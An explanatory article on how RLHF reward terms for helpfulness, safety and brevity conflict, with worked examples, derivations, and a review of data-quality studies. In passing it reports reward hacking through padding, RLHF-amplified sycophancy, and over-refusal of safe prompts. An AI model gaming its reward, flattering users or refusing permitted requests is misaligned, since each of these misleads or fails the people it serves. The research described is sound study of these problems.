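# Conflicts between helpfulness, safety and brevity in reward models

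## What is the reward made of when a language model is trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. The model writes an answer, a scoring system gives it a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training chat assistants.

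Developers want answers to be useful, harmless and concise, so they build the reward from several parts, called reward terms, which can conflict. If someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, a warning about fumes makes the answer safer but longer. A refusal is short and harmless but doesn't help the person clear the drain. Because the model is trained on the combined reward, it can get worse at one goal while the total goes up.

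In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response.

### From preference pairs to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on example answers until it can follow instructions. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on preference judgements. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe became standard around the time of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 prompts for the third.

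The judgements are usually comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses and picks one. The pair goes into the data set as a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r.

Turning these picks into scores takes a statistical model, and the common choice is the Bradley-Terry model of paired contests. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If r stands for the logarithm of the strength, the probability depends only on a difference of scores:

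P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over the data set:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

When the two responses get equal scores, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The reward model is typically a language model with one small added layer that converts the language model's final internal state into a single number.

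Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert notes, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. One rater may prefer an answer for its accuracy and another for its warm tone or its length, but the data record both choices the same way.

### From the score to a changed policy

With the reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy π that maximises

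E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the first part is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which in the standard setup is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. A response that is now four times as probable as under the reference adds log 4, or about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 that costs 0.14 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (The problem has an exact solution, which reweights the reference policy's responses according to their reward.)

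The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy optimised against its score for long enough will produce responses that the reward model rates highly and people do not, which is called over-optimisation. Some developers omit the penalty. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) set β to zero in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* and reported no extreme drift, though they checked only by looking over the outputs.

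How does the algorithm raise the probability of good responses? In outline, it multiplies the push on each sampled response by that response's advantage, meaning how much better or worse than expected it scored. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the main algorithms as successive answers to the question of how to estimate this quantity. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic, which saves a good deal of memory, and samples a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is then

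A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Both algorithms also limit how much a single update can gain by changing a response's probability.

PPO and GRPO differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO, in its usual form for language models, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the penalties add up over the response. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) argues in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this may implicitly penalize long answers. GRPO instead puts the KL term directly into the training loss. If that argument is right, a developer who switches from PPO to GRPO may also remove a penalty on length without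 changing any reward term.

### What the three names measure

"Helpfulness" in a reward is whatever raters preferred when asked to choose the more helpful answer. The AI company Anthropic set an early pattern with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents, and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit.

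Bai and colleagues collected separate data for harmlessness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and then marked the *more harmful* of two replies. The other reply was less harmful but not necessarily good. Bai and colleagues thought this procedure was likely "not ideal for teaching good behavior". A reward term built from such data favours replies without harmful content, including bare refusals.

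Other projects measure safety by rating single answers instead of comparing two. Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict ratings between 0 and 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. Projects use similar names for different quantities, so a gain in "safety" in one paper need not correspond to a gain in another.

Brevity is the odd one out, since a program can count tokens and no rater needs to be involved. A typical length penalty appears in the baseline that *OrderGrad* (2026) uses for comparison, in a setting where the main term is correctness:

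r = r_correct − 0.2 · L / L_max

The correctness term is 0 or 1, L is the response's length in tokens, and L_max is 3,072. A correct answer of 1,536 tokens scores 0.9. Because the penalty depends only on the number of tokens, a repeated sentence lowers the score as much as a necessary caveat of the same length.

Learned and counted terms are not fully separate, however. The DeepSeek-AI Team's published reward-model prompt has a judge consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise, all in one verdict. A score trained on such verdicts already reflects a preference for brevity before anyone adds a length penalty. When raters prefer thorough answers, their verdicts train the score to favor length instead.

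### Where the goals meet

A single reward model can combine several goals. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, then trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on the mixture. The balance between the goals depends on how many comparisons of each kind go in, how consistent they are, and how the model generalises from them, rather than on an explicit weight. The mixture needs both kinds because models trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other, systematically favouring the wrong answer.

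Developers can also keep the goals separate for longer by training a reward model for each. DeepSeek did this for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, training one reward model on responses ranked for helpfulness and another on responses ranked for harmlessness. Meta likewise used two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models and balanced them during PPO. With separate reward models, developers choose the balance between the goals and can change it later. Li and colleagues, for example, planned to raise the weight on safety and continue training if their finished model failed on a set of sensitive prompts. The model passed, so they kept the original weighting.

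The remaining arrangement adds a rule to a learned score. The rule can check whether code runs or whether an answer has the required format, and length penalties usually enter the reward this way too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) trains a small Llama model using a frozen, existing reward model and a length penalty of adjustable strength λ. The strength of the rule is hard to choose in advance. For reasoning models trained on correctness, *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) notes that a large λ may make the model collapse into short, wrong answers, while a small λ may hardly shorten anything, and that the right value depends on how much padding the model's answers had to begin with.

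Separate terms generally come together in a weighted sum. Each reward term r_i gets a fixed weight w_i, and the total is

R = Σ w_i r_i

Suppose a user asks, "My drain is blocked. What should I pour down it?" The short answer is "Pour in a caustic drain cleaner, wait half an hour, then flush." The long answer adds eighteen words to those twelve: "Wear gloves and goggles, and never add a second cleaner, because certain mixtures can give off poisonous gas." The scores below are invented for illustration, and the length term is minus the number of words divided by 100.

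| Reward term | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Length | 1 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| Total R | | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The long answer scores 0.07 higher, so training will make warnings of this kind more common. Doubling the weight on length changes the scores to 0.71 for the short answer and 0.60 for the long one, so training will then remove the warning. The switch happens at a length weight of about 1.39, where the penalty for the 18 extra words equals the reward for the warning. A developer who raised that weight to reduce waffle would have no particular reason to expect a change in safety.

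GRPO computes its advantage from R alone, so a gain of 0.1 in R has the same effect whether it comes from brevity or safety. Li and colleagues gave all four of their aspects a weight of 1, but the aspects may still differ in influence, because a term whose scores vary widely between responses changes the total more than one whose scores hardly vary. Developers can also combine rewards in other ways, such as multiplying them or treating one as a constraint that the policy must satisfy.

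Recent training recipes also combine different goals outside the reward. Lambert describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a developer trains several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model to learn from all of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 uses more than ten. Laboratories are far from unanimous about the method, and each specialist still needs its own reward.

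### The Pareto front

Weights express a choice between goals, and it helps to know what there is to choose from. Imagine that a developer trains four versions of a model and measures each on helpfulness and safety, out of 100:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 90 |
| D | 60 | 60 |

Version B is better than version D on both goals, so D is a poor choice whichever goal the developer cares about more. Choosing among A, B and C is harder, because switching from any one of them to another gives a better result on one goal and a worse result on the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

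The weights in a weighted sum determine which point on the front scores highest. With equal weights, B scores highest with 140 points, against 130 each for A and C. If helpfulness counts three times as much as safety, A scores highest with 310, against 280 for B. Version D scores lower than B under any pair of positive weights.

A drop in helpfulness after safety training can be a necessary trade or a partly avoidable loss. Going from A to B loses 20 points of helpfulness, and if the front is where these measurements place it, the developer has to give up some helpfulness for the extra safety. Going from A to D loses 30 points, 10 of them for no benefit. The size of the drop therefore does not establish that the goals conflict to that extent. The training may have ended short of the front, and better data or a better reward model might recover the difference. In practice, nobody knows the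 true front. Developers know only the models they have trained, and a new method can show that a trade that seemed necessary was partly avoidable, as in D.

### A reward with several terms: Kimi k1.5

Published descriptions of complete rewards are fairly rare. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one of the clearer ones. The model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its reward has terms for correctness and length.

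The correctness term is always 0 or 1, but how it is set depends on the type of problem. For programming problems, a rule checks whether the code passes the test cases. Mathematical answers are harder to check by rule because the same answer can take different forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). For these, the team trained a reward model that takes the question, a reference answer and the response, and checks only whether the response is correct, not whether it is pleasant or useful. They built two versions, each from about 800,000 labelled examples. In manual spot checks, the version that outputs a score directly was right 84.4% of the time. The team used the other version, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was right 98.5% of the time.

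Even a yes-or-no check gives a lucky guess the same reward of 1 as a sound solution. The team therefore excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, along with any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning.

The team added the length term because responses grew much longer during training. The longer reasoning did improve performance, but it was expensive, and people often dislike it. For each problem the policy produces several responses, and the formula places each one between the shortest and the longest of them:

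λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length term for a correct response is λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. For an incorrect response, the term is λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. If all responses have the same length, the term is 0 for all of them. The length term is then multiplied by a weight and added to the correctness term.

Suppose that four responses to one problem have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, that only the middle two are correct, and that the weight is 1.

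| Tokens | Correct? | Correctness term | Length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | yes | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3,000 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 | no | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The shortest response gets no bonus for being short, because it is wrong. With any weight below 2, every correct response scores above every incorrect one, because length can lower a correct response's score by at most half the weight. When all the responses to a problem are wrong, the correctness term is 0 for each of them, and only their lengths can make their scores differ. The reward therefore still favours brevity on problems the model cannot solve.

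The Kimi Team trained without a length penalty at first and then applied one at a constant strength, because early experiments suggested that penalizing length from the start may slow learning. The objective also includes a KL penalty, measured against the policy at the start of each iteration rather than the original model. DeepSeek likewise updated its reference policy periodically when training R1. This kind of penalty limits the size of each step but does much less to limit the total change, so over thousands of steps a policy can move far from the original model.

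## Why does training give up the goal that costs least to lose?

When a reward is a weighted sum, a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. Suppose longer answers score much higher on helpfulness and slightly lower on brevity. Training then makes long answers more common, even though brevity has a positive weight, because the loss in brevity lowers the total reward by much less than the gain in helpfulness raises it.

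A developer can use the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, to predict which reward term will fall. They first find the policy that maximises this objective, then calculate how each term's average changes as β gets smaller.

### The policy that maximises the reward

For a single prompt, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

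The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(R(y)/β), which grows with the reward. Dividing by Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, sets out the proof in an appendix. The KL penalty is the policy's average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the whole objective fits into one average:

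−β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z · π*(y). Substituting that gives

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Under this formula, only differences in reward matter. In the drain-cleaner example, the answer with the safety warning scored 0.07 points higher than the short answer. At β = 0.1, that difference doubles the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 1,100. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. A developer who rescales the whole reward therefore also changes how strongly training favors higher-reward answers.

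### How each term changes

The quantity 1/β measures optimisation pressure. At zero pressure the policy stays at the reference, and as the pressure rises, high-reward responses take up more of the probability. Differentiating the formula with respect to 1/β gives the rate for a single response:

rate of change of π(y) = π(y) · (R(y) − average R)

A response with above-average reward gains probability and one with below-average reward loses it. To get the rate for a reward term, multiply both sides by the response's score on that term and add up over all responses:

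rate of change of the average r_i = Cov(r_i, R)

The covariance is positive when responses that score above average on term i also tend to have above-average total reward, and negative when they tend to have below-average total reward. Since R is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(r_i, R) = w_i Var(r_i) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j Cov(r_i, r_j)

The variance Var(r_i) measures how much the term's score differs between responses. If the term's weight is positive, its weighted variance pushes the score up. But if responses that do well on this term tend to do badly on the others, the covariance is negative, and the score falls when that outweighs the weighted variance.

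This is a standard property of exponential tilting, which means reweighting a distribution by an exponential factor. It requires no assumptions about language models, and it also holds for quantities not included in the reward, which have a weight of zero.

The weighted sum of the terms' rates is Var(R), which cannot be negative. The average total reward therefore never falls as the pressure increases. A developer who watches only the total will see it rise whether or not one of its terms is falling.

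The condition is simplest when all the terms have the same variance. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) states it for rewards rescaled to a variance of 1, where the covariances become correlations. For two terms with weights of 1 and 0.5, the lighter term falls if the correlation is below −0.5. The heavier term cannot fall, because even a correlation of −1 leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is positive. Without this rescaling, a term whose score changes easily can dominate training whatever its nominal weight.

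Real training only approximates the ideal optimum, so the covariance may not predict what happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tests it on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For a yes-or-no property like this, the covariance has the same sign as the average reward of responses that agree with the user minus the average reward of those that correct the user. In the paper's experiments, this gap predicted the direction in which behaviour moved. Sycophancy is an unwanted behaviour rather than an explicit reward term, but the same algebra covers both.

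The result also has a version for a single training step. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses a small step that changes each token's probability according to its advantage, which comes from comparison with a teacher model. If later behaviour stays fixed, the expected task reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between task reward and advantage. Where that covariance is negative, a step towards the teacher lowers the expected task reward, so training can improve one quantity at the expense of another before it reaches its optimum.

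### An example with four responses

Suppose a policy can give only four responses to a prompt and is equally likely to give each at first. The scores are invented. Response B could be a long, careful set of instructions, and response D could be a curt refusal.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Brevity | Total R | Probability at start | Probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
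| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

All three weights are 1, so the total is the sum of the scores. The average total at the start is 2. Responses A and C have that total, so at first their probabilities don't change, and training only moves probability from D to B. Each unit of probability moved lowers average brevity by 1 point and raises average helpfulness by 3. Safety stays the same because both responses are safe.

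When the pressure reaches β = 1, average helpfulness has risen from 0.63 to 1.29 and safety from 0.75 to 0.80, while brevity has dropped from 0.63 to 0.37. At the start, brevity has a variance of 0.172, a covariance of −0.453 with helpfulness and a covariance of 0.031 with safety. With all weights at 1, these terms of the covariance formula add up to −0.25, so brevity starts to fall as the pressure increases.

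To keep brevity from falling at the start, the developer would have to raise its weight to about 2.45. At that weight, the weighted variance offsets the other two terms, which add up to −0.453 + 0.031 = −0.422. At any smaller positive weight, brevity falls at the start even though the reward favors it. The next table gives the averages at β = 1 for several brevity weights, with the other two weights kept at 1.

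| Weight on brevity | Helpfulness | Safety | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1.62 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

When brevity has a weight of 3, it rises to 0.74 and helpfulness drops to 0.44, below where it started. The weight on helpfulness is still 1 and the four responses are unchanged. Training now gives up helpfulness because a point of brevity adds three times as much to the reward as a point of helpfulness. All three terms rise at the start only when the weight on brevity is between about 2.45 and 2.66.

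Training gives up a goal when doing slightly worse on it loses less total reward than the policy gains elsewhere. The goal's name has no effect. If someone swapped the labels on the safety and brevity columns in the first table, safety would be the term that fell from 0.63 to 0.37. A developer who considers safety essential and brevity a matter of style has to build that difference into the reward, because the formula won't otherwise reflect it.

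The trade-offs between goals also change during training. Safety does not change at the very start because the three safe responses have an average total of 2, the same as the unsafe response C. As B becomes more likely, the safe responses' average rises above C's total, and safety increases. The covariance between helpfulness and safety even changes sign, from negative in the starting policy to slightly positive at β = 0.5, where B has 78% of the probability. Measurements on the starting policy may therefore not hold later in training.

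Some of the lost brevity also doesn't matter. Response D is short, but few users want a curt refusal to a reasonable question, and training the model away from it lowers average brevity. The developer has to look at which short responses disappeared to find out whether a drop matters.

The word "cheap" has another sense in this literature, where it describes features that are easy to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training increases features, such as padding or a deferential tone, that are easier to produce than real improvements in quality. This is compatible with training giving up the goal that is easiest to lose, because when an easily produced feature raises one reward term, as in the familiar case of longer answers, the policy can gain by sacrificing another.

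### Paying for the tasks that can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job can be measured. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect the teacher to work harder, while critics expect the teacher to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure.

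In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on the total effort. The worker keeps adding effort to a task until the extra pay equals the extra cost. If only one task pays, moving an hour to it from the unpaid task earns more money for the same total effort, so the unpaid task gets none. They prove that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when one of the tasks can be measured well. Their example is a home-repair contractor who could earn a bonus for finishing on time, but whose attention to detail nobody can measure. If the job is worthless to the homeowner without any such attention, the best contract has no bonus.

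The result depends on effort on one task making effort on the other more costly. For a perfectly measured task 1 and an unmeasurable task 2, their formula for the best rate of pay on task 1 reduces to

pay rate = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on task 2 rises with the effort already spent on it. If both values are 1 and the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the best rate is 1. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is instead 0.5, the tasks compete and the best rate falls to 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, work on one task makes the other easier and the best rate rises to 1.5. In that case, test-based pay would be a good idea, because a teacher who taught more basic skills would also teach more of the rest.

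The argument also assumes that a contractor who receives no bonus is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, and to divide it as the homeowner asks. If the contractor did nothing without incentive pay, the fixed wage would be useless.

A language model doesn't get tired or find effort unpleasant, so the model of the worker does not apply directly. Its goals compete because probabilities must add up to 1 and an answer cannot be both long and short. Holmstrom and Milgrom's practical advice still applies, which is that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the incentive for competing tasks. In the four-response example, a developer can stop the initial fall in brevity by raising brevity's weight above 2.45 or by cutting the weight on helpfulness from 1 to below about 0.45. The second method doesn't require a better measure of brevity, but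 the policy gains less helpfulness.

### Goals that the reward leaves out

A goal with no reward term has a weight of zero, so it has no weighted variance of its own to push it up. In the row for a brevity weight of 0, brevity falls to 0.21, compared with 0.37 at a weight of 1. Every reward leaves something out. For example, a developer might include terms for helpfulness, safety and brevity but none for admitting uncertainty.

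In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that optimises such an incomplete objective. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective, the proxy, includes only some of them. A shared limit on resources keeps the attributes from all rising at once, and each attribute has a minimum value.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates this with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so an even split gives 5 on each and a total value of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement and no score can go below zero, the optimum is 7.07 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's plot, the total value rises at first, then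 levels off and falls as the system continues to optimise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. As long as one of them is above the minimum, the machine can lower it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. They note that this outcome is not necessarily bad. A second theorem shows when the outcome becomes as bad as one likes, and it needs stronger assumptions:

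- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any attribute always uses up more of the shared resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, together with some technical conditions.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches its minimum.
- The machine keeps optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

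RLHF satisfies these conditions only partly. A safety score between 0 and 1 cannot fall without limit, although the harm behind a score of 0 might be much worse than the score suggests. The KL penalty also stops the optimisation well before the proxy reaches its maximum. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect omitted goals to suffer, but it does not prove that they collapse in any particular training run. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists a similar concern about how far the paper's results apply to current real-world settings.

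Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use a version of the marginal price, called sensitivity, which measures how much the person's utility changes for each unit of the shared resource spent on an attribute. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with score s is 1/(2s). This is 0.1 at a score of 5 and 0.07 at a score of 7.07, so optimizing the incomplete proxy keeps putting resources where the person gains least.

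So one of their remedies is for the designer to put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, let the machine optimise for a while, and then choose again. Each round improves the person's utility if the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. Alternatively, the machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, but someone would have to know what those attributes are.

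### When the prediction fails

Training doesn't have to choose between reward terms that rise together. In tool-calling experiments, Olaleye and colleagues set the rewards for format, length and structure to zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together. With four rewards, their shared variation accounted for 57% of the variance in the weighted sum the researchers analysed. When rewards are linked in this way, a term can improve even if its own weight is tiny. In ordinary answers, too, cutting repetition may make an answer both shorter and more helpful, at least until no repetition is left.

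Training also cannot reinforce a response that the policy never produces. A fifth response, E, that scored 2 for helpfulness and 1 each for safety and brevity would be at least as good as every other response on every term, so with enough pressure the conflict between the goals would disappear. If the reference policy gives E a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives E about 37% of the probability. But GRPO with groups of eight would include E in only about 0.8% of groups at the start. A short run might never sample E, and training would then favor B. The developer would see brevity fall and could conclude that helpful answers have to be long.

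The formula assumes training can set each response's probability separately. Real training changes shared parameters, so reinforcing one response also affects similar ones. This can make E more likely before training has sampled it, or less likely if it resembles low-reward responses. In the formula, a response with exactly zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

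The amount of training also matters, because a term that would eventually fall a long way may look stable in a short training run. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) approximates the KL divergence under weak pressure as half the variance of the reward multiplied by the square of the pressure, β. For the first four responses with all weights at 1, this gives 0.25 at β = 1, close to the exact value of 0.22. With a tenth of the pressure, the divergence is about a hundredth as large and the averages hardly move.

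A longer run can also reverse an early gain. With a brevity weight of 2.5, all three terms rise at first, so a developer who stopped at β = 2 would report an improvement on every goal. Average helpfulness rises from 0.63 to 0.65 at β = 2, then falls to 0.64 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only response A, whose helpfulness score is 0.

A rise followed by a fall is also the classic sign of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with GPT-3-era models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against these models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

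They fitted simple curves to the gold score, using the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the curve was

gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Here a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. The curve for reinforcement learning was slightly different, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more preference data generally led to better gold scores.

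In these experiments, the decline came from errors in the smaller reward models. The four-response example contains no errors, yet brevity still falls because the trade raises the weighted sum. A more accurate reward model would reduce over-optimisation but would not by itself protect a goal whose loss lowers the sum only slightly. Stopping early can limit both kinds of loss. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

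## Is the conflict in the goals, in the preference data or in the reward model?

In the four-response example, the scores were given, and brevity fell because the short responses scored poorly on helpfulness. In practice, a reward model learns the scores from people's choices. When helpfulness and safety scores conflict, the cause may be the request, because some requests have no answer that is both fully useful and safe. It may be the labels, if raters rewarded a refusal when a useful and safe answer was possible. It may also be the reward model, because a single network may not learn both goals well even from sensible labels.

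A developer needs to know the cause of a conflict because the remedies differ. Relabelling the data can't resolve a conflict between the goals, since instructions for a poisoning are harmful however they are labelled. If the labels are bad, a bigger reward model may only reproduce them more accurately.

### Requests with no good answer

If someone asks for step-by-step instructions for killing a person, a fully helpful answer provides them and a harmless one refuses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) accepts this as a real contradiction but attributes much of the reported trade-off to poor data and oversimplified objectives.

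Often the harm depends on who is asking. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who wants information about a system's vulnerabilities, who could be an administrator trying to fix the system or an attacker trying to break in. If both type the same words, the policy has to help both or neither. More context can reduce this conflict. A request for a post supporting a strong national defence looks harmless by itself, but less so if the model has just refused to write one promoting military aggression.

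Refusing a request can also be unsafe. Huang and colleagues point out that a refusal can worsen symptoms in someone with mania or psychosis, just as harmful information can.

These examples show that some of the conflict lies in the goals, but not how much. Even among the prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke Anthropic's model, Chehbouni and colleagues found "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?" A reply can easily be both entertaining and safe, so if a reward model prefers a refusal, the goals are not the reason.

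### What the raters chose

Those prompts belong to HH-RLHF, the public data set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. In its harmlessness part, the preferred reply is only the less harmful of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these preferred replies, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
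- 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed. It produced gibberish, repeated the question or said it did not understand.
- 43.7% were harmful, and the rater had picked them because the alternative was worse.

The training data for the reward model therefore contains nearly four failures for every acceptable reply, all with the same label. The exact shares depend on the researchers' judgement, since they sorted the data themselves and only one person read each conversation. But the imbalance is large enough that moderate disagreement would not remove it.

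To see what models learn from such labels, Chehbouni and colleagues took three older models without extensive safety training and made two versions of each using Direct Preference Optimization. They trained one version on the helpfulness data alone and the other on the full data set, then tested both on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
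|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data taught the models to refuse unsafe prompts, but it also led them to refuse harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, which is called over-refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's outputs after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question, like the failures that raters had preferred.

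Over-refusal was also linked to particular words in the training data. The terms "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, appeared more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. After training on the full data, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2 Large refused fewer safe XSTest prompts (23%, down from 34%), but it also refused fewer unsafe ones (49%, down from 61%). The same filtering hardly changed how often Pythia refused safe prompts.

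### A benchmark with finer labels

A test can also create the conflict if it counts every refusal of a sensitive request as right and every other reply as wrong. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models. They collected replies from 14 language models to real users' prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good reply should have, then scored the replies on a five-point scale, so one harmless reply could score higher than another. For instance, a request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, but a reply to someone who mentions self-harm should also show care.

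Annotators agree less often on finer distinctions. In a sample of harmlessness pairs, human annotators agreed with RMB's labels 78% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time with the labels of RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that only distinguishes refusing from giving a harmful answer.

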